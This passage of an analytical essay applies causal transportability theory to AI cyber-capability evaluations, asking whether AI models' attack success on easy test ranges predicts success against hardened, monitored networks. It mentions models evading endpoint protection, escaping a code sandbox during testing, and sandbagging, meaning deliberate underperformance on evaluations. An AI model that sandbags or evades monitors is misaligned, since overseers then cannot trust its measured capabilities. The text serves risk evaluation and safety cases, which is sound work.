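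2. An analyst can replace an intervention with an observation when no hidden or unadjusted common cause connects the variable to the outcome.
3. An analyst can drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

To check whether a result is transportable, the analyst starts with P(y | do(x), s), the probability of outcome y under intervention x in the target population s, and tries to rewrite it so that do(x) and s never appear in the same term. The source experiment can then supply any term that contains do(x) but not s, and observing the target population can supply any term that contains s but no intervention.

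In the cholesterol example, the analyst first splits the expression by the value of Z:

Σz P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

Rule 1 removes s from the first term, because Z and X block the path from the selection node to the outcome. Rule 2 replaces do(x) with x in the second term, because no hidden factor connects the treatment with cholesterol. This leaves the formula given earlier. In the age example, the last step uses rule 3 instead, because a treatment cannot change anyone's age.

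Finding the right sequence of steps by hand can be hard. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) gave a procedure that either returns a transport formula or stops at a particular pattern of arrows and hidden causes. They proved that the procedure is complete, meaning that when it stops, no formula exists. In every such case, one can build two models that fit the diagram and all the data but give different answers for the target population, so a larger sample won't help.

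The procedure is complete only relative to the diagram. If the diagram is wrong, the formula may be wrong too, and the procedure will not detect the error. The proof also assumes that the functions behind the variables could have any shape. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that an analyst willing to assume something about the shape, such as that one variable can only change another in one direction, may draw conclusions that the diagram alone does not support.

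Researchers who have a formula before starting a study can also avoid paying to collect data they don't need. For one diagram with several intermediate variables, Pearl and Bareinboim derived a formula that leaves out two of them and requires only two distributions from the target population.

### A result that cannot carry over

The smallest diagram for which transport is impossible has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that affects both, and a selection node pointing at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl use two models to prove that transport is impossible in this diagram.

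Half of all people have a hidden trait. People with the trait choose to take the drug, and people without it don't. In the source population, a person recovers if they have the trait or take the drug, but not both. So nobody recovers when people choose for themselves, and half recover in a trial that gives the drug to everyone.

The rule for recovery is different in the target population, and it depends on the model. In model A the rule is reversed, so people recover if they have both the trait and the drug, or neither. In model B everyone recovers, with or without the drug.

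| Share who recover | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source, people choose for themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Source, everyone gets the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Target, people choose for themselves | 100% | 100% |
| Target, everyone gets the drug | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain everything researchers could learn by running a trial in the source population and observing the target population. Both models match all three rows, but the drug would work for half of the target population under one model and for everyone in it under the other.

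Without the hidden factor, researchers who could see outcomes in the target population could still estimate the drug's effect there, despite the selection node on the outcome. They could compare people there who did and didn't take the drug, although the original trial would then contribute nothing. If nobody has seen outcomes in the target population, a selection node on the outcome rules out transport even without a hidden factor, because recovery there could follow any rule. Testers who have attacked only easy targets are in that position if they think hardening changes how attacks succeed in ways their measurements don't capture.

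The obstacle can arise without directly involving the outcome. In the cholesterol example, a hidden factor that affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol creates the same pattern one step earlier, with cholesterol in place of recovery. The cholesterol formula therefore requires that no such factor exists, unless researchers run the extra trial.

### Several sources and limited experiments

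Two experiments can sometimes answer a question that neither can answer alone. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, describe a treatment that affects survival only through a biomarker, a measurable sign of the disease. One source population matches the target in how the treatment changes the biomarker but not in how the biomarker affects survival. A second source matches the target only in how the biomarker affects survival. Because of hidden common causes, neither source is enough on its own, even with observations from the target. Together they give

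P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P⁽ᵃ⁾(z | do(x)) P⁽ᵇ⁾(y | do(z))

where a and b label the two sources. If the treatment improves the biomarker in 60% of patients in source a, and in source b 90% of people survive with an improved biomarker and 50% without, the estimate for the target is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%.

The formula uses each study only for the mechanism it shares with the target. An ordinary meta-analysis instead pools the studies' overall results, but averaging results from two populations that each differ from the target doesn't in general give the right answer for the target.

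Researchers also can't always run every experiment they would like. In *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, Bareinboim and Pearl allow for experiments on only some variables in each source, and for a few experiments in the target population itself. How researchers distribute experiments across sources can matter as much as how many they run. In one example with two sources and two variables, researchers can compute the target effect if they can intervene on both variables in the same source, but not if they can intervene on only one variable in the first source and only the other in the second. In another example, no single source is enough, but experiments spread across two sources are.

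*General Transportability* (Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) gives the most general version. It covers any mixture of observations and experiments from populations that differ in known places, and it is also complete. When its algorithm fails, researchers must either collect different data or make stronger assumptions.

### Overlap and other assumptions

The transport formulas also require overlap, meaning that the source experiment must include every relevant kind of case found in the target population. The age formula uses a success rate for each age group in New York. If the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody over 80, it provides no rate for that group, and the formula can't be completed even with an accurate diagram.

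How much an untested group matters depends on its share of the target population. Suppose a treatment hasn't been tested on people over 80, who make up a tenth of the target population, and it works for half of everyone else. The overall success rate would be between 45% and 55%, since the treatment might work for none of the over-80s or for all of them. If the untested group made up nine-tenths of the population, the range would be 5% to 95%, which is nearly useless. Tests that include no defended networks leave a similarly wide range when most of the target population is defended.

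Even when two populations overlap, the overlap can be small. If a trial of 1,000 people includes four over 80, and people over 80 make up 40% of the target population, 40% of the estimate depends on those four people. They alone could contribute a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and enrolling thousands more younger people would not reduce it.

The theory also requires the two populations to have the same causal graph apart from the differences marked by selection nodes, although Pearl and Bareinboim explain how to relax this somewhat. The graph must have no loops, meaning a variable cannot cause something that in turn causes it. The formulas are for ideal data, so small samples and measurement errors add uncertainty.

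One person's treatment must also not affect another person's result, or must affect it in the same way in both settings. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, cite an example in which fertiliser may benefit each cocoa farmer in a small trial. If every farmer uses it, farmers as a whole can end up worse off, because the larger harvest changes the market. Reweighting the trial results to match the country's mix of farmers wouldn't correct for that.

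### Where the causal knowledge comes from

The most important objection to this approach, also made by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, is that it requires knowledge that randomised trials let researchers do without. Trials are attractive largely because researchers can estimate an effect without understanding everything that causes the outcome, but they need that understanding to apply the result elsewhere with Pearl and Bareinboim's methods, and in most fields nobody has it. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, quotes their complaint that this requires "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure".

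Pearl answered that the new assumptions are easier to defend than the ones that randomisation avoids. Researchers may have no idea why patients choose a treatment but know a good deal about how two populations differ. They also have some control over whom they recruit for a trial. Control over recruitment gives his answer only limited support, however, because Pearl and Bareinboim's 2014 paper sets aside differences that arise from how researchers choose a sample. It deals only with differences that already exist between populations, such as those between Los Angeles and New York, which researchers running a trial cannot control.

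In their reply, Deaton and Cartwright recommended Pearl and Bareinboim's work but pointed out that researchers must know some of the differences between the populations and also that the other relevant mechanisms are the same, because a missing selection node means that a mechanism is the same in both. The theorems specify which facts must hold, but the reasons to believe that they do hold have to come from theory, observation and other experiments. Deaton and Cartwright doubt that any formal system can supply those reasons.

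They are right about this, and Pearl's claim that completeness makes the problem of generalising "solved" is too strong. He and Bareinboim solved the step from assumptions to conclusions, which still leaves a lot open. In the proxy example, two different accounts of New York fit the same figures on language proficiency but lead to different answers.

But researchers need causal knowledge even if they don't draw a diagram. Anyone who applies the Los Angeles result to New York unchanged is assuming, whether or not they say so, that every relevant mechanism is the same in both cities. Pearl's best argument is that if the analysis shows an assumption to be necessary, every other method needs it too, unless another assumption takes its place.

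The diagram is also useful when an analyst's knowledge is incomplete. Pearl and Bareinboim argue that it shows what is missing and how far the conclusion depends on it. An analyst who is unsure whether some mechanism is the same in both populations can add a selection node there and run the procedure again. If a formula still exists, the analyst can settle the doubt by measuring the quantities in it. If not, the next experiment should study that mechanism.

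## How does the theory apply to an attack on a defended network?

In the theory's terms, the AI model is the treatment, a successful attack is the outcome and the networks are the patients. If the hardened networks differ from the tested ones only in configuration, the theory gives an estimate for the hardened networks. If they also have live defenders and the tested ones had none, it gives only a wide range, and the analyst needs another assumption or experiment to narrow it.

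### The arrows

A simple diagram of such an attack has six variables. Model and budget covers the AI system, its scaffold and its token limit. Starting access is where the attack begins and which logins the attacker already has. Configuration covers security updates, login rules and the connections between machines. A foothold is control of a first machine or account inside the company. Detection and response is whether software or people notice the intruder, and how they respond. The outcome is whether the attacker reaches the objective.

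- Model and budget → foothold, detection and response, objective
- Starting access → foothold, detection and response, objective
- Configuration → foothold, detection and response, objective
- Foothold → detection and response, objective
- Detection and response → objective

One of these twelve arrows runs from the model to detection because some models are better at hiding than others. On *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, leading models could alter their malicious code to get past a machine's defences.

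Speed also affects detection. Zorz reports that on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. Nobody was watching, so the slower model was at no greater risk of being caught. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time. Two models with the same score on an unwatched range could therefore perform very differently when a security team is watching.

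Starting access affects detection because an intruder with a stolen password may look like an employee. It also needs its own arrow to the objective because a good starting position can let an attacker skip a stage. In Zero Energy, for example, a router fault let a model reach the domain controllers, the machines that manage accounts across the network, without first breaking into any of the outward-facing machines.

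The testers set both the model and the starting access, so no arrows point to either. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes this control as a strength of cyber ranges, which let researchers fix the attacker's access, observe the defence and replay a break-in. Records of real crimes lack this control, so if criminals use their best tools against the best-protected companies, those tools will look worse in the records than they are.

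The diagram also needs a dashed, two-headed arrow between configuration and detection, since a company that spends heavily on security probably has both tighter settings and more staff. The diagram must not contain loops, but real attacks go back and forth. For example, defenders may reset a password and the intruder may break in again. One way to avoid loops is to count only the first foothold and treat everything the defenders do afterwards as a single response.

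### The selection nodes

Three variables get a selection node when the source is a set of easy networks and the target is a set of hardened ones.

The node on starting access is there because real attackers may begin somewhere else. Testers can remove it by starting their attacks where a real intruder would. The node on configuration is there because the target population may have a different mix of settings, and the node on detection and response is there because the same intrusion may provoke a different reaction. On a range without defences, nothing reacts to the attacker, so the mechanism behind detection and response is trivial.

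Foothold and objective have no selection nodes, and most of the risk lies in omitting those nodes. Without one on foothold, the analyst assumes that a given model with given access is equally likely to break into any two networks with the same configuration, whichever population they come from. Without one on objective, the analyst assumes that an intruder who is already inside and faces the same configuration and response is equally likely to reach the objective in either population. Both assumptions require "configuration" to include everything about a network that matters to an attacker, apart from its defenders.

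The move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy touches all three nodes, but none of them completely.

| Variable | What changed | What neither range tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | From already inside a company network to a machine with a network connection but no login | Getting past Zero Energy's outward-facing machines without help from the router fault |
| Configuration | From weak settings to tight ones | Cloud login services, real users and leftover old systems |
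| Detection and response | From nothing to automated endpoint protection | Security staff or AI systems that respond to an attack |

"Objective reached" also meant different things on the two ranges. The model had to take over the whole network on The Last Ones, and on Zero Energy it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account in the research division. A selection node can't represent this difference, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. An analyst would have to choose one definition and rescore the runs from the range that used the other.

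The gaps in the table also matter for companies without a security team. According to Zorz, AISI itself cautions that most organisations use cloud login services and that fully on-premises networks are now unusual. A target population of typical companies therefore includes many configurations that no run on either range covers.

### Why unnoticed attacks are a poor comparison

The success rate on The Last Ones, where every attack goes unnoticed, doesn't carry over to unnoticed attacks on a monitored network. Defenders are least likely to notice attacks that stall early, so those attacks are overrepresented among the unnoticed ones. An analyst therefore can't correct for defenders just by looking at the attacks that nobody noticed.

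Suppose that half of all attacks gain a foothold, and that an attack with a foothold always succeeds unless defenders catch it. On an unmonitored network, nobody notices any attack and 50% succeed. On a monitored network, defenders catch 80% of the attacks that gain a foothold and notice no others. Out of 100 attacks, 60 go unnoticed, but 50 of these never gain a foothold. The other 10 succeed, so the success rate among unnoticed attacks is 17%.

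In the separation test, detection is a collider because its selection node and the foothold both point to it. Comparing only unnoticed attacks therefore opens a path from the selection node through the foothold to the objective. In this example, comparing only unnoticed attacks that gained a foothold would close the path again. That may not be enough in practice, because an attack's tactics can affect both how likely it is to be detected and whether it succeeds, and testers may not have recorded the tactics. It is safer to record whether a network has live responders, because that is settled before the attack begins.

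### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Testers run one model, with the same budget and starting access, against many networks that have no live responders. It succeeds on 80% of the loosely configured networks and 20% of the tightly configured ones. Four-fifths of the tested networks are loose, so the overall success rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

In the target population only a tenth of the networks are loose. If none of them has live responders either, the analyst keeps the two success rates and changes the weights:

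0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

The calculation relies on the missing selection nodes, which represent the analyst's assumption that a tight network in the target population is as hard to break into as a tight network in the tests. It also needs overlap between the networks tested and those in the target population. If the testers had attacked only loose networks, they would know the success rate for just a tenth of the target population, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Someone with only the results from The Last Ones would be in roughly that position.

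The estimate of 26% is also less certain than the 68%, because it depends almost entirely on the tight networks. If the testers attacked 80 loose networks and 20 tight ones once each, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points for the 26% and about 8 for the 68%. Testing more tight networks would help, but they take a long time to build. Constantin reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

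Now suppose that half of the target population has live responders, and that a tenth of the networks in each half are loose. The half without responders still has a success rate of 26%, so it contributes 13 percentage points to the overall rate. The tests provide no information about the other half. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if the model fails against every network there, to 63%, if it beats every one. The range is 50 points wide because half of the population is untested.

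The upper bound is hard to believe because it requires a model that beats only 20% of tight networks without responders to beat all of them with responders. Monotonicity, the assumption that adding a defence never makes an attack more likely to succeed, rules this out. With responders present, the model can therefore succeed on at most 80% of loose networks and 20% of tight ones, or 26% of that half of the population. The range for the whole population shrinks to between 13% and 26%. The lower bound stays at 13% because monotonicity doesn't limit how effective the responders can be.

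The tests provide no evidence for monotonicity because they included no responders. Monotonicity can also fail, for example when an attacker takes over a defensive tool.

Whether the range is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about real use should be rated no higher than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. By this rule, a claim about how often the model beats monitored networks has almost no support, because it needs evidence about responders. The claim that the model would beat at least 13% of the target population doesn't need that evidence, because even perfect responders would protect only the monitored half of the networks. A government deciding whether the model could do serious damage might need only this weaker claim.

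### Adding a trial with responders

The testers could go further and hire a security team. They attack some networks with the team on duty and others without it, choosing at random, and find that the team stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the same share applies in the target population, the success rate against monitored networks is 40% of 26%, or about 10%. The overall rate is then

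0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 18.2%

The analyst no longer needs monotonicity, because the trial measures the responders' net effect directly. The analyst must instead assume that responders stop 60% of otherwise successful attacks on both loose and tight networks, and the trial may offer little evidence for that. If the trial used the same mix of networks as the original tests, about 6% of the otherwise successful attacks would be on tight networks, compared with 69% in the target population.

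Suppose the 60% is right for loose networks and nobody knows the figure for tight ones. If responders stop no attacks on tight networks, the overall rate is about 24%, and if they stop all of them, it is about 15%. So the trial has only narrowed the range from 13–26% to 15–24%. Reporting a single figure of 18% makes the result look much more precise than it is. Testers who want a single figure should run most of the trial on tight networks.

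Another assumption is that responders stop a constant share of attacks. In a trial with the original mix, they would lower the success rate from 68% to about 27%, a drop of 41 percentage points. Subtracting the same 41 points from the target population's 26% would give a negative success rate. Assuming a constant share at least gives a possible rate, but the trial alone doesn't establish that this rate is correct.

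Finally, the monitored and unmonitored halves of the population may have different mixes of networks. If security teams work mainly at companies with tight settings, all the loose networks might be in the unmonitored half. One-fifth of that half would then be loose, and its success rate would be 32%. The monitored half would be entirely tight, with a rate of 8%. The overall estimate would rise from about 18% to 20%. The change is small, but to calculate it the analyst has to know how often tight settings and live responders occur together, not just how common each is.

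### A planted route that nobody recorded

These calculations can all be wrong if something else drove success in the tests. Suppose the people who built the test networks planted an easy route into some of them, and the analyst has no record of which. The figures below are again invented, but they produce exactly the success rates in the example.

| Tested networks | Share with a planted route | Success with the route | Success without it | Overall success |
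|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 75% | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Tight | 25% | 65% | 5% | 20% |

Nobody has planted a route into any network in the target population. If those networks have no comparable weakness, the correct rates are 35% and 5%, and the overall rate without responders is 8%. The reweighted estimate of 26% would then be more than three times the correct overall rate.

The bounds also fail. When half of the networks have live responders who stop 60% of otherwise successful attacks, the true rate is 5.6%, below even the widest range of 13% to 63%. That range holds however well responders perform, but only if configuration captures every other relevant difference.

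On the diagram, the route is a seventh variable with arrows to the foothold and the objective, and with a selection node of its own. Comparing networks with the same configuration does not block the path from that node through the route to the objective. Configuration is partly standing in for the route, as language proficiency stood in for age in the example from Pearl and Bareinboim, and the relation between the two differs between the populations. Adapted to networks, their formula for the success rate within one configuration is

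P*(y | do(x), c) = Σr P(y | do(x), c, r) P*(r | c)

where c is the configuration and r is whether an easy route exists. The 20% success rate on tight networks carries over only if the same share of tight networks has an easy route in both populations.

If the testers recorded the routes, the analyst can apply this formula and get 8%. But the record doesn't help if every test network had a planted route, because then there are no results from networks without one. According to Constantin, all of AISI's ranges before Zero Energy had planted routes.

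Testers can also read the logs to see how each successful attack got in. If every success used the planted route, the overall success rate is a poor predictor of success on networks without one. The model might still have succeeded there, since a model that finds an easy way in may not look for another. To find out, testers have to remove the route and run the model again, or use targets where nobody planted anything, as Irregular does with real software and hardware.

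Unrecorded advantages can also arise by accident. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. If testers don't fully reset a network between runs, they may credit a model with work that an earlier one did. AISI noticed the router fault in Zero Energy and published it, so analysts can allow for the head start instead of mistaking it for skill.

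Testers can also underestimate the model's success rate. A newly built range has no forgotten accounts or half-retired servers, while a real company with tight settings may have both. Suppose 30% of the tight networks in the target population contain an accidental route as useful as the planted ones. The model would succeed on 23% of tight networks, but testers who had used only clean ranges would have predicted 5%.

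## When does an easy-target result set a limit on hardened-target performance?

An easy-target result sets a useful limit on hardened-target performance when the model nearly always fails on the easy targets. The limit holds only if hardening opens no new ways in, the testers got the model's best performance, and the hardened targets require the skill the model lacked. If the model usually succeeds on easy targets, the result hardly limits its performance on hardened ones.

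### The four inferences

If hardening never helps the attacker, the success rate on hardened targets is at most the rate on easy ones. Failure on easy targets is then evidence of failure on hardened ones, and success on hardened targets is evidence of success on easy ones. This limit doesn't support inferring success on hardened targets from success on easy ones, or failure on easy targets from failure on hardened ones.

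| Result | Inference | Does monotonicity support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on easy targets | Failure on hardened targets | Yes |
| Success on hardened targets | Success on easy targets | Yes |
| Success on easy targets | Success on hardened targets | No |
| Failure on hardened targets | Failure on easy targets | No |

A model's success rate on easy targets is an upper limit on its success rate on hardened ones, so a low rate rules out more than a high one. A model that beats 5% of easy targets can beat at most 5% of hardened ones, while a perfect score sets no limit. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's published figures, reports that the model scored only 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months.

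Inferring easy-target performance from a hardened-target result is safer than the reverse. SecurityWeek reported that Astra chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain root access, which is full control of the machine. If removing protections never makes a system harder to attack (monotonicity), Astra could also gain root access to that system without its protections.

Success on an easy target still provides some information about hardened ones. Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a new model can beat an easy network and a 10% chance that it can beat a hardened one, and that any model able to beat the hardened network can also beat the easy one. If the model proves unable to beat the easy network, the chance that it can beat the hardened one drops to zero. If it succeeds, that chance rises to 25% (10% divided by 40%). But if the testers were already 95% sure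 that it could beat the easy network, success raises the chance to only about 10.5%. Success on a range that every new model beats therefore provides almost no evidence about performance on hardened targets.

A few failures don't set a tight limit either. If a model fails all ten of its attempts on a network, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 companies would break into about ten.

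### Inability arguments

Developers infer failure on hardened targets from failure on easy ones in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on inability, meaning that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. To support this claim, the developer lists dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the system lacks each one.

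*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an AI system can't enable even the easiest cyberattacks, it is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding cases. Under the template, the developer first lists risk models, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a method and a target. It must test at least those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. The developer then picks proxy tasks for each risk model, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and sets a threshold based on how well people of different skill levels do on them.

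In the template's main example, the claim is that an AI system can't raise someone without technical expertise to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical national infrastructure. This is a claim about uplift, which can be larger on hardened targets than on easy ones even if monotonicity holds. The inference from easy targets to hardened ones is safe only if attackers who have the model's help still rarely succeed on easy targets, because uplift on hardened targets can't exceed that success rate.

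The template treats novel attacks separately. Developers can't list them in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the system. In 2024 they wrote that no language model had led to a novel kind of cyberattack. But Thesis9 reports that on Zero Energy, both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. If a model can invent its own techniques, failing with a list of familiar ones would not set a limit on what it can do.

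### Failures that a better attempt would reverse

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. If they do it badly, they record an inability the model doesn't have. AISI found, for instance, that models solved about 8% of its short cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these needed up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded them all as failures. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that testers need large budgets to find out what recent models can do.

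AISI's test of GPT-5.5 isolates the effect of the token budget. The test used six tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

The scaffold can matter even more. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine but no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the whole intrusion. When the firm gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, that model matched the leader. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits from alarming findings, but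 the result is enough to show that a model's failure without a scaffold is not a reliable upper limit on its capability.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept a limited effort for a novice. For a sophisticated attacker, they want testers to improve the prompts and tools, and train the model further on examples of the task, until more work brings little gain. Even that may not be enough for a government, which may have a private collection of software flaws to train on. They suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for such improvements.

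A model might also sandbag, meaning it deliberately does worse than it can. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models but plausible for later ones. Further training on successful examples may bring out a hidden ability, but it can fail if the examples are poor, so it doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Claims that a model can't do something also go out of date. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change its estimates considerably, as happened when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower. A safety case should therefore name the exact model version, scaffold and budget used in the failed attempts.

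### Failures on a skill that the hardened target doesn't require

The first Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT steps. That failure sets a limit on what it could do to other plants only if an attacker there has to get past similar steps. An intruder who starts with a stolen login for the control room would skip them.

Testers can check this by finding the step that stopped each run in the logs, then asking whether every route into the hardened target includes a similar step. If the runs stopped at different steps, they may share a more general cause, such as losing track of a long plan, which would be more likely to limit performance on other targets too.

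People usually judge how easy a task is by how easy humans find it, which is a problem for testing the "easiest" cases first. AISI notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, and easily complete others that humans find hard. GPT-6 Astra did better on the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard than on the medium ones. A model that fails a beginner's exercise may therefore still have the skills that a hardened target requires, but this is less likely if it fails a wide variety of easy tasks.

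### Defences that help the attacker

Monotonicity fails when a defence gives attackers a new way in, such as a defensive tool they can take over. These failures weaken inability arguments the most, because those arguments start from a low success rate.

Suppose a tool stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed but gives a way in to 30% of those that would otherwise fail. On a network where attacks succeed 80% of the time without the tool, the rate falls to

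0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

On a network where only 4% succeed without it, the rate rises to

0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 30% ≈ 31%

The tool that protects the first network severely damages the second. A tester who measured 4% on undefended networks and treated it as an upper limit would be wrong by a factor of almost eight.

Hardening software can also help attackers. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model had to escape from a sandbox for running code. In the software's public source code, it found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The fix revealed a flaw still present in the installed version, and the model had a working attack five hours after the developers added it. They didn't release the corrected version until four days later, so the fix temporarily made every existing copy easier to attack.

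Even if adding a defence never raises an attacker's success rate, that rate isn't guaranteed to be lower across hardened companies than across easy ones. A hardened company is rarely just an easy company with extra defences. It may be larger, use different software and have more old accounts, and any of these could help an attacker. The testers therefore also have to argue that these other differences don't outweigh the defences.

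### How small losses compound

Small changes in the success rate at each step compound over a long attack. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 95% of the time completes the attack about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If hardening lowers the success rate at each step to 85%, the model completes the attack about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to task length, proposing that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so a model that completes one-day tasks 50% of the time completes two-day tasks 25% of the time. Ord found that this fitted results on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, about as well as METR's own curve. He did not claim it would hold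 for other kinds of task.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but they seldom are, because a model does better on some networks than on others. Suppose the model completes every step on half of the networks and has a 70% chance of completing each step on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 85%, but it completes a ten-step attack about 51% of the time instead of 20%.

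METR's data show that tasks differ in this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Failure seems to depend much more on the task than on bad luck during an attempt.

Ord later changed his mind and concluded that a model's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's success curves can't establish this either. A constant, falling or rising risk within each task can produce the same curve, depending on how much the tasks differ. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations, but Zhao argues that a clear answer requires experiments that vary the length of a single task.

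Success at one step can also make success at the next more likely. Suppose three machines have the same protection, and a model has a 52% chance of evading it on any one of them. The model gets past all three 14% of the time if its attempts are independent, but 52% of the time if a trick that works on one machine works on all of them.

A model's success rate also depends on whether it can retry failed steps. If it has an 85% chance of success on each try and gets two tries per step, it completes a ten-step attack about 80% of the time. If defenders lock it out after its first mistake, that rate falls to about 20%, even though no step has become harder.

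Whether or not the steps are independent, an attack can't succeed more often than the model gets past its hardest unavoidable step. If every attack must pass a certain login check, and the model gets past it in 10% of attacks, including retries, then at most 10% of attacks succeed. For ten unavoidable steps that the model passes 85% of the time each, the ceiling is 85%, far above the 20% success rate expected if the steps were independent. This ceiling is therefore low only when the model nearly always fails at least one unavoidable step.

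### Placing targets on a difficulty scale

With a scale of difficulty, a tester could estimate the success rate on hardened targets instead of only limiting it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, provides one:

logit P = a(θ − b)

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, b is the target's difficulty, and a is how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P).

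Suppose a is 1, an easy network has difficulty 0 and a hardened one has difficulty 3. A model with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time on the easy network and 12% of the time on the hardened one. A newer model with ability 3 succeeds 95% and 50% of the time. The improvement is 22 percentage points on the easy network and 38 on the hardened one, so the formula can explain why a small gain on easy targets sometimes comes with a large gain on hardened ones.

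But the tester needs to know how difficult the hardened network is. Measuring this directly requires a model to attack that network, which is the test the scale was meant to replace. Many researchers instead use the time a human expert would need as the measure of difficulty. METR plots the logit of a model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and reads off the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

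AISI calculates similar horizons for cyber tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and are like those in AISI's collection. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in that collection and relied on estimates for the rest. The best models now solve even the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, almost every time, so AISI can no longer use the collection to measure how quickly their success falls as tasks get longer.

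The Last Ones provides a rough check on such extrapolation. Without a token cap, GPT-5.5 solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. If we cautiously assume that its true success rate on eight-hour tasks was 95%, it would complete a 20-hour task 88% of the time under Ord's rule. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on it three times in ten. Human time predicted success poorly here, even though both the short tasks and the range were undefended.

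Two targets that take a human the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Zhao describes an analysis of METR's data by Moss (2026) in which allowing for such differences moved the 80% time horizon by about a factor of ten. Anyone who uses human time to set a limit on hardened-target performance should expect errors of that size.

### Is live defence on the same scale?

Using a single scale means assuming that the same kind of ability determines success on every target. If succeeding against live defenders requires a different ability, a model could improve on every undefended network without getting better at beating a security team.

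Irregular's results offer some evidence that evasion is a separate ability from general hacking skill. Evasion scores hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while the number of real products the models could break into rose sharply from Sol to Astra. Yet the Astra models also beat Zero Energy, which had endpoint protection. They may have got past it using general hacking skill, or had enough time to keep trying because nobody responded. There were so few evasion tasks that it's hard to conclude more.

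The time a task takes a human probably doesn't reflect everything that makes a defended network hard. Irregular found that Sol did worse when it had to make decisions quickly. Against live defenders, an attacker who needs 20 hours may get only two. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Both problems are likely on a network where defenders hide their response.

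Thesis9 reports that AISI couldn't put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and the scores help explain why. Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded, so Zero Energy's difficulty lies between their abilities. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with any true success rate above about 78%, which on the logit scale is anything from about 1.3 to infinity. A model that succeeded about half the time would have made the difficulty much easier to estimate. Zero Energy also had no live defenders, so even an exact figure would not show how difficult a monitored network would be.

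### Halving the probability or halving the odds

The choice of scale also affects how a tester applies the measured effect of a defence to new targets. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time and a defence halves its success. Halving the probability gives 20%, while halving the odds, from 2:3 to 1:3, gives 25%.

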